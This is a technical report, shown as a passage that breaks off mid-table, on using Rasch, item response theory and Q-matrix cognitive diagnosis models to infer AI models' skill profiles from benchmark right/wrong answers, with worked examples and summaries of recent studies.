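# Inferring AI models' skill profiles from benchmark responses with Q-matrix and Rasch models

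## Response patterns, item difficulty and the Rasch model

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure knowledge, abilities and attitudes, usually from people's answers to test questions. Its statistical methods use a table of right and wrong answers to infer things nobody can observe directly: how able each test-taker is, how hard each question is and, in some methods, which skills each question requires. AI researchers produce the same kind of table when they run language models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Since about 2016, some have analysed these tables with psychometric methods, at first mainly to study the questions and more recently also to shorten benchmarks and find errors in them.

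Each benchmark question is an item, and an AI model's answer to it counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The response matrix collects these scores, with one row per tested model and one column per item. Most published results keep only the row totals, in the form of accuracy, the share of ones. Suppose three AI models answer four items:

| | Item 1 (easy arithmetic) | Item 2 (hard arithmetic) | Item 3 (easy history) | Item 4 (hard history) | Total |
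|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A and B have the same total score but answered none of the same questions correctly. Someone who can read the questions would guess that A can answer arithmetic questions and B can answer history questions. How much of this could we infer from the ones and zeros alone?

The simplest thing to estimate from such a table is a single hidden ability, one number per AI model. Nearly all the work on AI benchmarks starts from this number, but it cannot contain a skill profile, which lists which skills a model has, as yes/no values or as levels. A skill is a hidden property that some items require and others do not.

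### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician, published his model in 1960. It was one of the first in item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models that predict answers from hidden abilities and properties of the items, according to *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025). The chance of a right answer depends on one subtraction:

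P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When an AI model of ability 1 faces an item of difficulty 0, the gap is 1 and the model's chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The chance is one half whenever difficulty equals ability, and the same model has a chance of about 0.12 on an item of difficulty 3. The scale is measured in logits, and raising ability by one logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.7.

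In the Rasch model every item separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. Real items differ in this, so the two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination as well as a difficulty:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

For ability 1 and difficulty 0, the chance of a correct answer is 0.73 at a discrimination of 1, 0.88 at a discrimination of 2, and 0.62 at a discrimination of 0.5. When discrimination is close to zero, the chance is close to 0.5 whatever the ability.

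### Estimating both from the table

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand; both have to come out of the response matrix. Getting from the probability of one answer to the probability of a whole row takes an assumption, local independence: once ability is fixed, a model's answers to different items are unrelated. With θ for ability and x₁ to xₙ for the answers to n items,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ)

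AI data can violate this for reasons unrelated to skill, as discussed later. Multiplying the probabilities of the rows together, treating the tested models as independent, gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the entire table under a proposed set of abilities and difficulties. Estimation finds the values that make the observed table most probable.

The most direct search for the abilities and difficulties alternates between the two. It begins with rough guesses, for instance from the share of models that solved each item. It then holds the difficulties fixed and adjusts each model's ability until the expected number of right answers matches the actual total in that model's row. Next, it holds the abilities fixed and adjusts each item's difficulty until the expected number of successes matches the total in that item's column. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop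 changing. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) use an alternating scheme for the two-parameter model and warn that convergence does not guarantee the best possible fit.

The response table does not fix the scale's zero point, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so every probability, unchanged. The analyst has to choose a zero, commonly the average ability. The two-parameter model also needs a choice of unit, because stretching the scale can be cancelled out by shrinking the discriminations. An item that every model solved has no finite difficulty estimate, since the fit keeps improving as the difficulty goes down. Some programs delete such items and others adjust the count by a small amount, as *TopicResponse* (2016), a study of online courses, explains. In *Auditing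 LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their collection, because every generative model gave the same answer.

Joint estimates of AI models' abilities and item difficulties may not converge to the true values, even with unlimited data, because each new model adds another unknown ability. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes the usual remedies. Marginal estimation assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution and averages over them. Conditional estimation removes abilities from the calculation, which is possible only because of the form of the Rasch model. Among AI models that solved exactly one of two items, the odds that they solved the first are exp(difficulty of the second − difficulty of the first), whatever the models' abilities. If 73 of 100 such models solved the first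 item, the second is harder by the logarithm of 73/27, or about one logit.

### Why the total is all that counts

The same cancellation has a price. Writing out the probability of a row under the Rasch model and collecting terms gives

P(row | θ) = exp(θ × total − sum of difficulties of the solved items) / product over all items of (1 + exp(θ − difficulty))

The ability θ touches the answers in one place only, where it multiplies the total. Which items make up the total affects the second term in the exponent, but that term is the same for every θ and cannot shift the estimate. Statisticians express this by calling the total a sufficient statistic for ability: anyone who knows it can throw the rest of the row away and lose no information about θ. Two AI models with equal totals on the same items must get the same estimate. (On different items they need not, which matters when a response matrix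 has gaps.)

Suppose responses from a large panel of other models have fixed the difficulties in the example at −1 for the easy items and 1 for the hard ones. The estimate for a total of 2 is the ability at which the four probabilities add up to 2. At ability 0 they are 0.73, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.27, so A, B and C all get 0. C's row is more likely than A's at this ability, with a probability of 0.29 against 0.04, but the ratio is the same at every ability. A's and B's rows are equally likely, so the fitted model does not distinguish the arithmetic specialist from the history specialist.

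The two-parameter model separates A and B but doesn't produce a skill profile for either. Its ability estimate depends only on a weighted total of right answers, in which each answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. If the arithmetic items have a discrimination of 1.5 and the history items 0.5, A's estimate becomes 1.27 and B's −1.27. B's success on the hard history item counts for little, and A ranks above B. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, found a similar effect with a three-parameter model, which adds a floor for lucky guesses. Among more than 3,000 AI models, between 23% and 31% moved by over ten places in the ranking when ability replaced accuracy, and models with identical accuracy received different ability estimates. These estimates measure a single quantity more finely, but they don't show what any one AI model is good at.

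What would separate A from B is in the leftovers, the differences between each answer and its Rasch probability:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at ability 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Leftover, Model A | +0.27 | +0.73 | −0.73 | −0.27 |
| Leftover, Model B | −0.73 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.73 |
| Leftover, Model C | +0.27 | −0.27 | +0.27 | −0.27 |

Under the Rasch model these leftovers are noise, unrelated from one item to the next. For A and B, however, the leftovers on items 1 and 2 share a sign, and those on items 3 and 4 share the opposite sign. Two rows are too few to show a connection, since chance alone produces each of these patterns about 4% of the time at this ability. If such rows turned up far more often than that among several hundred AI models, the leftovers on items 1 and 2 would be correlated for some reason other than overall ability.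 Local independence would then fail for a single θ, but it might hold if each AI model had two hidden values. A skill profile is a proposal about what those values are, and it needs a Q-matrix, a table showing which items require which skill.

### What item response theory does for AI benchmarks

Most applications to language models in 2025 and 2026 estimate one ability per benchmark and make use of the item estimates from the fit. One use is adaptive testing, long familiar in education, in which each answer determines the next question. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested checkpoints, which are saved stages of a model in training, by always asking the item with the highest Fisher information at the current ability estimate. An item with discrimination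 a and success probability P has Fisher information a² × P × (1 − P). For a given discrimination, this is highest when the checkpoint has an even chance of answering correctly, so weak checkpoints get easy items and strong ones get hard items.

The test covered six language models in training and 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark. To check validity, Hofmann and colleagues used a model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark aimed at the same capability. With ten adaptively chosen items per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for plain accuracy on ten random items. Ability estimates from random items were off by 14.1 places, so the statistical model and the adaptive choice of items each reduced the error. With 500 items, the gap narrowed to 8.3 places for the method and 9.1 for accuracy on random items.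 On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the method gave more valid and steadier scores than random sampling with a fiftieth of the items.

Hofmann and colleagues also tried statistical models with several abilities, and one with a single ability across all six benchmarks. Both were worse at predicting ranks from few items than a separate single ability for each benchmark. This is weak evidence on whether finer skills exist, because a second ability that shifts few ranks would add more estimation error than useful signal. Their method also assigns the same maximal difficulty to every item that none of the 102 AI models solved, so it soon runs out of informative items for a much stronger new model, and the item parameters need regular refitting.

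Li and colleagues built a similar system for finished models that stops when the ability estimate is precise enough. It reproduced ability estimates based on 5,600 items from HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, using only 41 of them, with an average error of 0.157 on the ability scale. Before fitting, they removed every item whose correlation with the total score was under 0.1. This is sensible for measuring one ability but risky for finding skills, because an item that depends on a rare skill unrelated to the rest of the benchmark also correlates weakly with the total score and is removed along with the defective items.

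The other main use is finding defective items. Hofmann and colleagues report that many items with low discrimination had a wrong answer key. Their adaptive procedure mostly avoids these items. A session of 100 MMLU items contained 0.01 known mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 under random selection. Land and Bikel looked for the errors directly, using 114 AI models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Their four-parameter model adds a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling is the probability that an arbitrarily strong AI model matches the answer key. They fitted each item twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0, and compared the fits. If the second fit is better, stronger AI models are less likely to agree with the key, and the most likely explanation is that the key is wrong.

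Of the 200 items with the highest scores on this comparison, 95% were mislabelled. One faulty key listed as correct the claim that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. The language model GPT-5.4 decided which items were mislabelled by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so a mistake that strong models share could be counted as an error in the key. A much cruder signal, disagreement between the key and the ten most able models, reached 91.5%.

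In Land and Bikel's data, one model's response pattern also revealed something its total score did not. Reward models are trained to score responses by how well people would like them. On the items flagged as mislabelled, one highly ranked reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the faulty keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Either its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or its developers had tuned it too closely to them; Land and Bikel point out that it is impossible to determine which from the responses alone. They also estimated a separate ability for each benchmark subset and found reward models stronger on preference questions than on factual ones. These estimates form a profile of sorts, but the items were grouped by the benchmarks' own labels rather than by the responses.

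### Where item-level data come from

All of this requires each model's score of one or zero on every question. Evaluators routinely discard these scores once they have an average, a practice that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticises. The main exception is the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face opened in 2023 to test openly available models on the same questions in the same order. The first version covered six benchmarks and about 7,400 models. In June 2024, Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced six harder replacements, arguing that models had reached human baselines on some of the old tests, that some had probably trained on test questions, and that some answer keys were wrong. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the second version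 had stopped taking submissions by 13 March 2025, with 4,576 models evaluated. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the project as archived, with over 11,000 models in all.

Researchers still use the archive. Li and colleagues took their matrices from the leaderboard, as did Hofmann and colleagues. Takayama and Shimizu combined its records with those of HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, and *BayesAME* (2026) sampled 300 of its models for a study of more efficient evaluation. But the archive contains no closed commercial models and nothing newer than March 2025, so it lacks the systems people most want profiled.

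Newer collections cover more items but have fewer responses to each. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduced OpenEval, which has 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items, or roughly 67 responses per item. Its individual datasets include between 11 and 252 models. Takayama and Shimizu stress that the number of distinct models limits how precisely the items' properties can be estimated, because asking one model the same question many times reduces noise in that model's row of the response matrix but doesn't add a new row.

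*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and public database covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, the largest effort by headline count. Those counts include results reported only as averages, since the file with item-level answers is optional. When contributors include that file, the data can be used for IRT, which Batzner and colleagues demonstrated by fitting a one-ability model to three datasets. They also reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official records item by item. On one reasoning task, the official answers from Pythia, an open model, were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low but non-zero score. In a response matrix, the empty answers would have appeared as a row of zeros, indistinguishable from a lack of skill.

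## How a Q-matrix links skills to answers

A Q-matrix is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each item and a column for each skill, in which a 1 means that the item requires the skill. In the earlier example, the columns would be arithmetic and history. The two arithmetic items would have a 1 in the first column, and the two history items would have a 1 in the second. From this table, an analyst can work out which answers each possible skill profile should produce and compare them with an AI model's actual answers. This comparison gives models A and B different profiles, although their totals are equal.

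In the simplest case, experts have already written the Q-matrix, and only the skill profiles need to be estimated. Learning both from the responses is much harder, and this report covers it later.

### Tatsuoka's fraction problems

Psychometricians usually trace the Q-matrix to a 1983 paper by Kikumi Tatsuoka of the University of Illinois, as Gu and Xu (2017) do in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability of the DINA Model*. Tatsuoka wanted to find the misconceptions behind students' wrong answers, and the 1983 paper dealt with subtracting signed numbers. The standard example comes from her later test of fraction subtraction. In the version most researchers use, 536 middle-school students answered 20 problems that draw on eight skills. Shang, Erosheva and Xu (2022) print the whole Q-matrix in *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models*. Here are four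 of its rows, without the three skills that none of these problems requires:

| Problem | Separate whole number from fraction | Find common denominator | Borrow from whole number | Subtract numerators | Reduce answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 − 3/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11/8 − 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 4/5 − 3 2/5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 3/5 − 4/5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These rows assume one solution method. A student who subtracts whole numbers and fractions separately has to borrow in the last problem, because 4/5 is larger than 3/5, but a student who first converts 7 3/5 to 38/5 does not. In *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis*, Tatsuoka (1987) made a separate Q-matrix for each method and warned that two experts who solve the problems differently may write entirely different Q-matrices.

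Tatsuoka's own method for using the table, called rule space, starts from the answers that a particular gap in knowledge would produce. A student who can do everything except borrow should miss every problem that requires borrowing and solve the rest. Wrong rules also produce patterns. For example, a student who always takes the smaller number from the larger gets the second and third problems in the table right and the other two wrong. Tatsuoka compiled 39 such patterns and placed them on a plane, with IRT ability on one axis and how unusual the pattern was for someone of that ability on the other. She plotted each student's real answers on the same plane and gave the student the diagnosis of the nearest pattern, allowing for random slips. Almost 90% of the 535 students who took a 40-item version were close enough to one of the patterns for a diagnosis, but this figure doesn't measure how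 many of the diagnoses were correct.

### The DINA model

Most later work drops the plane and gives each answer a probability that depends on the skill profile. Statistical models of this kind are cognitive diagnosis models. The basic one is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", which Junker and Sijtsma (2001) set out in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*. For each test-taker and item, let ξ be 1 if the test-taker has every skill the item requires, and 0 if any is missing. Then

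P(right) = (1 − slip)^ξ × guess^(1 − ξ)

The chance of a right answer is 1 − slip when ξ is 1 and guess when ξ is 0, because the exponents turn the other factor into 1. Each item has its own slip and guess. A test-taker who lacks one of three required skills has the same chance as someone who lacks all three, and skills that the item doesn't require make no difference.

Junker and Sijtsma point out that carelessness and luck, which the names "slip" and "guess" suggest, may be the least important reasons for an unexpected answer. Other reasons include a badly worded item, an error in the Q-matrix and a different method of solving the item. In AI benchmarks, a capable model can also appear to slip because the answer key is wrong or because the recorded output is empty, like those Batzner and colleagues found in the official records for Pythia.

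### Working out one profile

Suppose there are two skills, A and B, and three items. Item 1 requires A, item 2 requires B, and item 3 requires both. An AI model answers an item correctly with probability 0.9 if it has all the skills the item requires and 0.2 otherwise, so slip is 0.1 and guess is 0.2. The four possible skill profiles are equally likely at first. The model then gets item 1 right and items 2 and 3 wrong.

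DINA assumes local independence once the profile is fixed, so the three probabilities multiply:

| Profile | Item 1 right | Item 2 wrong | Item 3 wrong | Product | Probability of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.18 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 0.79 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The last column is calculated with Bayes' rule, by multiplying each product by the profile's prior probability and dividing by the sum of these figures over all four profiles. Equal priors cancel, so "A only" gets 0.576/0.729 = 0.79. Adding up the rows that contain a skill gives the probability that the AI model has it, which is 0.80 for A and 0.03 for B. The other three profiles all give the failure on item 3 the same probability, so it counts only against "both" and doesn't help identify which skill is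 missing.

With so few items, the priors strongly affect the result. Suppose that 45% of AI models have both skills, 45% have neither, and 5% have each skill alone. The same three answers then make "neither" the most likely profile, at 0.63, and "A only" drops to 0.32. Three more items with the same requirements and answers bring "A only" back up to 0.69. AI models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so such priors are realistic, and it takes more items to identify a model with only one skill.

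In practice, the slips, guesses and priors are also unknown and are usually estimated with the EM algorithm. It starts with rough values and uses them to compute every test-taker's profile probabilities, as in the table. The averages of these probabilities over all test-takers become the new priors. An item's new guess is the share of right answers among test-takers who lack a required skill, with each test-taker weighted by the probability of lacking one. Its new slip is the share of wrong answers among test-takers who have all the required skills, weighted by the probability of having them all. The algorithm repeats these steps until the values settle.

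The fraction test has eight skills, so summing over all possible skill profiles means going through 2^8 = 256 profiles per student. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) uses 28 skills for a mathematics benchmark. That makes about 268 million possible profiles, so the paper estimates one profile for each AI model directly instead of summing over all of them.

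In the fraction data, students who got every problem wrong are often diagnosed as having most of the skills, as Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2018) note in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*. One explanation is that the Q-matrix lists subtracting numerators as a requirement for nineteen of the twenty problems. DINA therefore predicts that a student who can't do this will fail nearly everything, whatever their other skills. A score of zero then gives almost no information about most of those other skills, so the diagnosis for them reflects whatever is common among the other students. An AI benchmark has the same weakness if every item requires, say, giving the answer in a fixed format.

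### When one skill is enough, or each one helps

In DINO, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'or' gate", a test-taker with any one of the listed skills has the full 1 − slip chance of answering correctly, and only those with none have to guess, as *The DINO model* sets out. Templin and Henson proposed the model in 2006 in a paper on measuring psychological disorders. Apart from noise, test-takers solve a DINA item only if they have every listed skill, and fail a DINO item only if they lack every one. Swapping right with wrong and having with lacking therefore turns one model into the other, so Gu and Xu's mathematical results for DINA also apply to DINO.

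G-DINA, the generalised version, allows each skill to help by a different amount. For an item that requires A and B, with each letter standing for 1 if the test-taker has the skill and 0 otherwise,

P(right) = b₀ + b₁ × A + b₂ × B + b₃ × A × B

Here b₀ is the chance of a correct answer with neither skill, b₁ and b₂ are what each skill adds alone, and b₃ is the extra effect of having both. The model reduces to DINA when b₁ and b₂ are zero, and to DINO when b₁ = b₂ = −b₃.

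The choice of rule can change a diagnosis completely. The next table uses the same three answers and equal priors, and only the rule for item 3 differs between columns. In the G-DINA column, an AI model with only skill A has a 0.5 chance of answering item 3 correctly, and one with only skill B has a 0.4 chance.

| Profile | Chance on item 3, DINA | Chance on item 3, DINO | Chance on item 3, G-DINA | Profile probability, DINA | Profile probability, DINO | Profile probability, G-DINA |
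|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| A only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Under DINO, a model with skill A should have solved item 3, so its failure is strong evidence that it lacks A. The most likely profile then becomes "neither".

G-DINA includes the other two, but it needs a separate probability for every combination of required skills. That means four for an item with two skills and 32 for an item with five, while DINA always needs two. Since no OpenEval dataset covers more than a few hundred AI models, many of these combinations would contain few AI models or none. Researchers who study physics tests have used both DINA and G-DINA. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) kept DINA for three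 tests because measures of fit showed no need for the more complex model. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) chose G-DINA for a widely used mechanics test on the grounds that DINA's all-or-nothing rule was too restrictive.

### Skills as levels

Multidimensional IRT gives each test-taker a level on every skill instead of a yes or no. For two skills,

log-odds of a right answer = weight₁ × θ₁ + weight₂ × θ₂ − difficulty

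where θ₁ and θ₂ are the levels. A weight of zero means that the item doesn't involve the skill. In the multidimensional Rasch model the analyst fixes the weights beforehand, and a row of the Q-matrix can serve as the weights for an item. (An analyst who estimates all the weights freely can also rotate the skill axes without changing the fit, a problem discussed later.) The single total that was sufficient in the ordinary Rasch model gives way to one total per skill. Models A and B from the earlier example have arithmetic totals of 2 and 0 and history totals of 0 and 2, so this model tells them apart.

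Because skill levels are added together, strength in one skill offsets weakness in another. On an item that gives two skills a weight of 1 each and has a difficulty of 2, test-takers with levels of (1, 1), (3, −1) and (5, −3) all have a 50% chance of answering correctly. This is reasonable if a strong reader can work out the answer despite knowing little about the subject, but much less so for a calculation in which every step has to be right.

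Levels don't have to offset each other, however. Junker and Sijtsma also describe Embretson's multicomponent latent trait model, which computes a separate Rasch probability for each skill and multiplies them. If both parts of the item have a difficulty of 0, the same three test-takers have chances of 0.53, 0.26 and 0.05. The model resembles DINA because one weak skill is enough to make a correct answer unlikely, but it treats skills as levels.

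### A Q-matrix that explains only difficulty

A study can use both a Q-matrix and a Rasch model without estimating any skill profiles. Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model, from the 1970s, keeps a single ability for each test-taker and uses the Q-matrix to break down the difficulty of the items:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − sum of the contributions of the required skills

If skill A adds 0.5 to an item's difficulty and skill B adds 1.5, an item that requires both has a difficulty of 2. This can explain why some benchmark questions are harder than others. But Models A and B still get the same ability estimate, as they do in the ordinary Rasch model.

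Junker and Sijtsma illustrate the difference with reasoning tasks taken by 417 primary-school pupils. The pupils compared neighbouring objects in a series, such as sticks of increasing length, and then had to infer how two objects they had not seen together compared. A longer series meant more premises to remember. The Rasch model fitted well once the researchers had removed tasks and pupils with only zeros, but a good fit does not rule out separate skills. Fischer's model could have shown whether an extra premise makes the tasks harder on average, but not whether a particular child struggled with remembering premises or with reasoning about weight, which a teacher would want to know.

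The item difficulties that Junker and Sijtsma report also suggest that contributions to difficulty don't always add up. Going from three premises to four raised the difficulty by 4.2 logits for sticks and 4.1 for clay balls, close to the equal increases that Fischer's formula requires. But going from two to three raised it by 2.3 for sticks and 7.4 for balls, and no single contribution for the third premise can match both.

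### Do AI benchmark items require every listed skill?

Liu and colleagues chose DINA for their mathematics benchmark because solving a multi-step problem usually takes several skills together. That assumption is reasonable when a benchmark scores only the final answer, since one bad step is enough to make the answer wrong, but it fits other items less well.

Some problems can be solved in more than one way. For example, if a question asks how many numbers below 1,000 have a certain property, one AI model might use an argument from number theory, while another checks every number. If each method requires a single skill, DINO is the right choice. If the argument requires skills A and B and the checking requires C, the requirement is "(A and B) or C", which neither DINA nor DINO can represent. G-DINA can if the item's row lists all three skills, but it needs eight probabilities.

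If AI models differ consistently in the method they use, it is better to group them by method and use a separate Q-matrix for each group, an approach Junker and Sijtsma mention. This doesn't work when a test-taker changes method from item to item. For example, quite a few of Tatsuoka's students converted to improper fractions only when a problem would otherwise have required borrowing, and she could not diagnose them with her two tables, which each covered a single method.

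Multiple-choice items pose another problem, because an AI model can sometimes find the answer by elimination. With four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Suppose that skill A is enough to rule out two options, but knowing the answer takes both A and B. An AI model with only A then has a 0.5 chance of answering correctly. DINA uses the same guessing probability for every AI model that lacks a required skill, so its estimate falls between 0.25 and 0.5, and AI models that are good at eliminating options look more likely to have B than they are. G-DINA handles this case correctly. DINA is still adequate if any AI model can dismiss the wrong options as implausible, because the guessing probability is then high for all of them.

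The wrong option a model picks can also be informative, but a response matrix of zeros and ones doesn't record it. In a dissertation at Columbia University, Elbulok adapted a multiple-choice version of DINA that uses the chosen options to diagnose misconceptions as well as missing skills.

A yes/no profile also poorly describes an AI model that has a skill only to some degree. Suppose that 20 items each require one skill, with the same slip of 0.1 and guess of 0.2 as before, and that the prior probability that the AI model has the skill is 0.5. If it answers 12 of the 20 correctly, DINA gives a probability of 0.80 that it has the skill. If it answers 11 correctly, the probability is 0.10. One answer almost reverses the diagnosis, although both results suggest a skill that works a little more than half the time.

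Shang and colleagues avoid this by giving each skill a score between 0 and 1. The chance of a right answer is an average of the chances under the yes/no profiles, weighted by the scores. For an item that requires A and B, an AI model with a score of 0.5 on A and 1 on B has a chance of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. On the fraction test and an English test, this partial-mastery model fitted the students' answers better than the yes/no version and led to substantially different conclusions about which skills they had. The partial-mastery model suits AI items on which a weak skill remains an obstacle however strong the others are, while multidimensional IRT suits items on which other skills can make up for the weak one.

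### Expert-supervised profiles of AI models

All of these methods need a Q-matrix, and benchmarks rarely come with one. Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026), in *Curriculum Brain*, consider writing it by hand the main reason why schools hardly use cognitive diagnosis at all. Expert tables aren't fully reliable either. Tamboli and colleagues cite a study of a 20-item reading test in which the best language model agreed with a validated Q-matrix more closely than any of four human raters, with a kappa of only 0.63. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

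In *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*, a teaching module from 2000, Gierl, Leighton and Hunka recommend defining the skills first and writing items to match. They advise against starting with an existing test and identifying its skills afterwards, because the items may not separate the skills of interest. Profiling AI models on existing benchmarks takes this second approach.

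In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a Q-matrix to profile 41 AI models from their answers to the mathematics items of three benchmarks. A language model proposed abilities for each item and sorted them into a hierarchy, which experts reviewed in full. The language model then filled in the Q-matrix for 35 abilities, from branches of mathematics to multi-step problem solving, and experts checked a random 10% of this work. Each profile gives an AI model's level in each ability as a number between 0 and 1. A small neural network turns these levels into the chance of a right answer, and is constrained so that a higher level in a required ability never lowers that chance. The network can learn from the responses how far strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another.

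To test the profiles, they predicted answers to items they had held back. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89 within a benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.86 when predicting from one benchmark to another. These are good predictions, but many answers can be predicted from the AI models' overall strength and the items' difficulty alone.

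Zhang, Gong and colleagues also compared each ability estimate with the AI model's accuracy on the items that require the ability. The correlation was above 0.7 in at least two of the three benchmarks for 18 of the 35 abilities. The estimates and the accuracy come from the same answers, which weakens this evidence. A more independent check compared how estimates of the same ability ranked the AI models on different benchmarks. For abilities with more than ten items in each benchmark, the median rank correlation was 0.66. But an AI model that is good at mathematics in general would rank high on every ability in every benchmark, so correlations of this size could appear without 35 separate skills.

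## Estimating the Q-matrix from responses alone

Without experts or item text, the only evidence about which items share a skill is who solves them. Test-takers who solve one item that requires a skill tend to solve the others that require it, and this leaves a trace in the response matrix. The trace is easiest to see when nobody slips or guesses. Suppose that a hundred test-takers answer four items and produce only four different patterns:

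| Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Test-takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

The pattern of who solved which items is enough to work out the skills each item requires, if there are two skills and a test-taker needs every skill that an item requires. The success rates alone don't help much, because items 1, 2 and 3 each have 60 successes. The same 60 people solved items 1 and 3, so these items require the same skills. Twenty people solved item 1 but not item 2, and twenty others solved item 2 but not item 1, so each of these items requires a skill that the other doesn't. With only two skills, item 1 must require just one of them, say A, and item 2 just the other, B. The 40 people who solved both item 1 and item 2 are also the only ones who solved item 4, so it requires A and B. *A Semi-supervised Learning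 Method for Q-Matrix Specification* uses the same rule to work out the requirements of new items from those of known ones.

The answers don't show which skills A and B are, and swapping the two names would fit them equally well. With three skills, other Q-matrices would also produce this table. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, prove when only one Q-matrix is possible under the DINA model. The next section covers their result.

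Noise weakens the pattern but does not remove it. If every item has a guess probability of 0.2 and a slip probability of 0.1, the success rate on each of items 1, 2 and 3 is 62%. The chance of solving both items 1 and 3 is then 50%, compared with 40% for items 1 and 2. For two unrelated items with the same success rates, it would be 38%. All the methods below use such differences, and they are difficult mainly because there are so many possible Q-matrices and skill profiles to consider.

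### Searching for the nearest ideal answers

Tiffany Barnes, an American computer scientist, described an early search method in 2003. Chung and Johnson (2018), in *An MCMC Algorithm for Estimating the Q-matrix in a Bayesian Framework*, cite it among the few earlier attempts at the problem. The search starts from a random Q-matrix and works out the ideal answers for each skill profile, meaning the answers without slips or guesses. It then assigns each test-taker to the profile with the closest ideal answers and counts the mismatches. In the example above, a test-taker with the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 is one mismatch from "A only" and one from "both", so either assignment adds one to the total error.

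The search then changes one entry of the Q-matrix, recalculates the total error and keeps the change if the error is lower. It goes through all the entries repeatedly until no change lowers the error, then starts again from other random Q-matrices in case it had reached only a local minimum. To choose the number of skills, Barnes began with one and added more until the error per test-taker was small enough or another skill barely reduced it.

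Each candidate Q-matrix produces up to 2^K ideal patterns for K skills, and the search has to compare every row of the response matrix with them. The error also counts all mismatches equally, even though on a multiple-choice test a lucky guess is much more common than a slip on an easy item.

### Matching joint success rates

Liu, Xu and Ying (2013), in *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix*, replaced the individual rows with success rates for items and combinations of items. For a proposed Q-matrix, they build a second table, the T-matrix, which lists the profiles that can solve each item or combination. Here is part of the T-matrix for the example:

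| Solved | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Items 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Items 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

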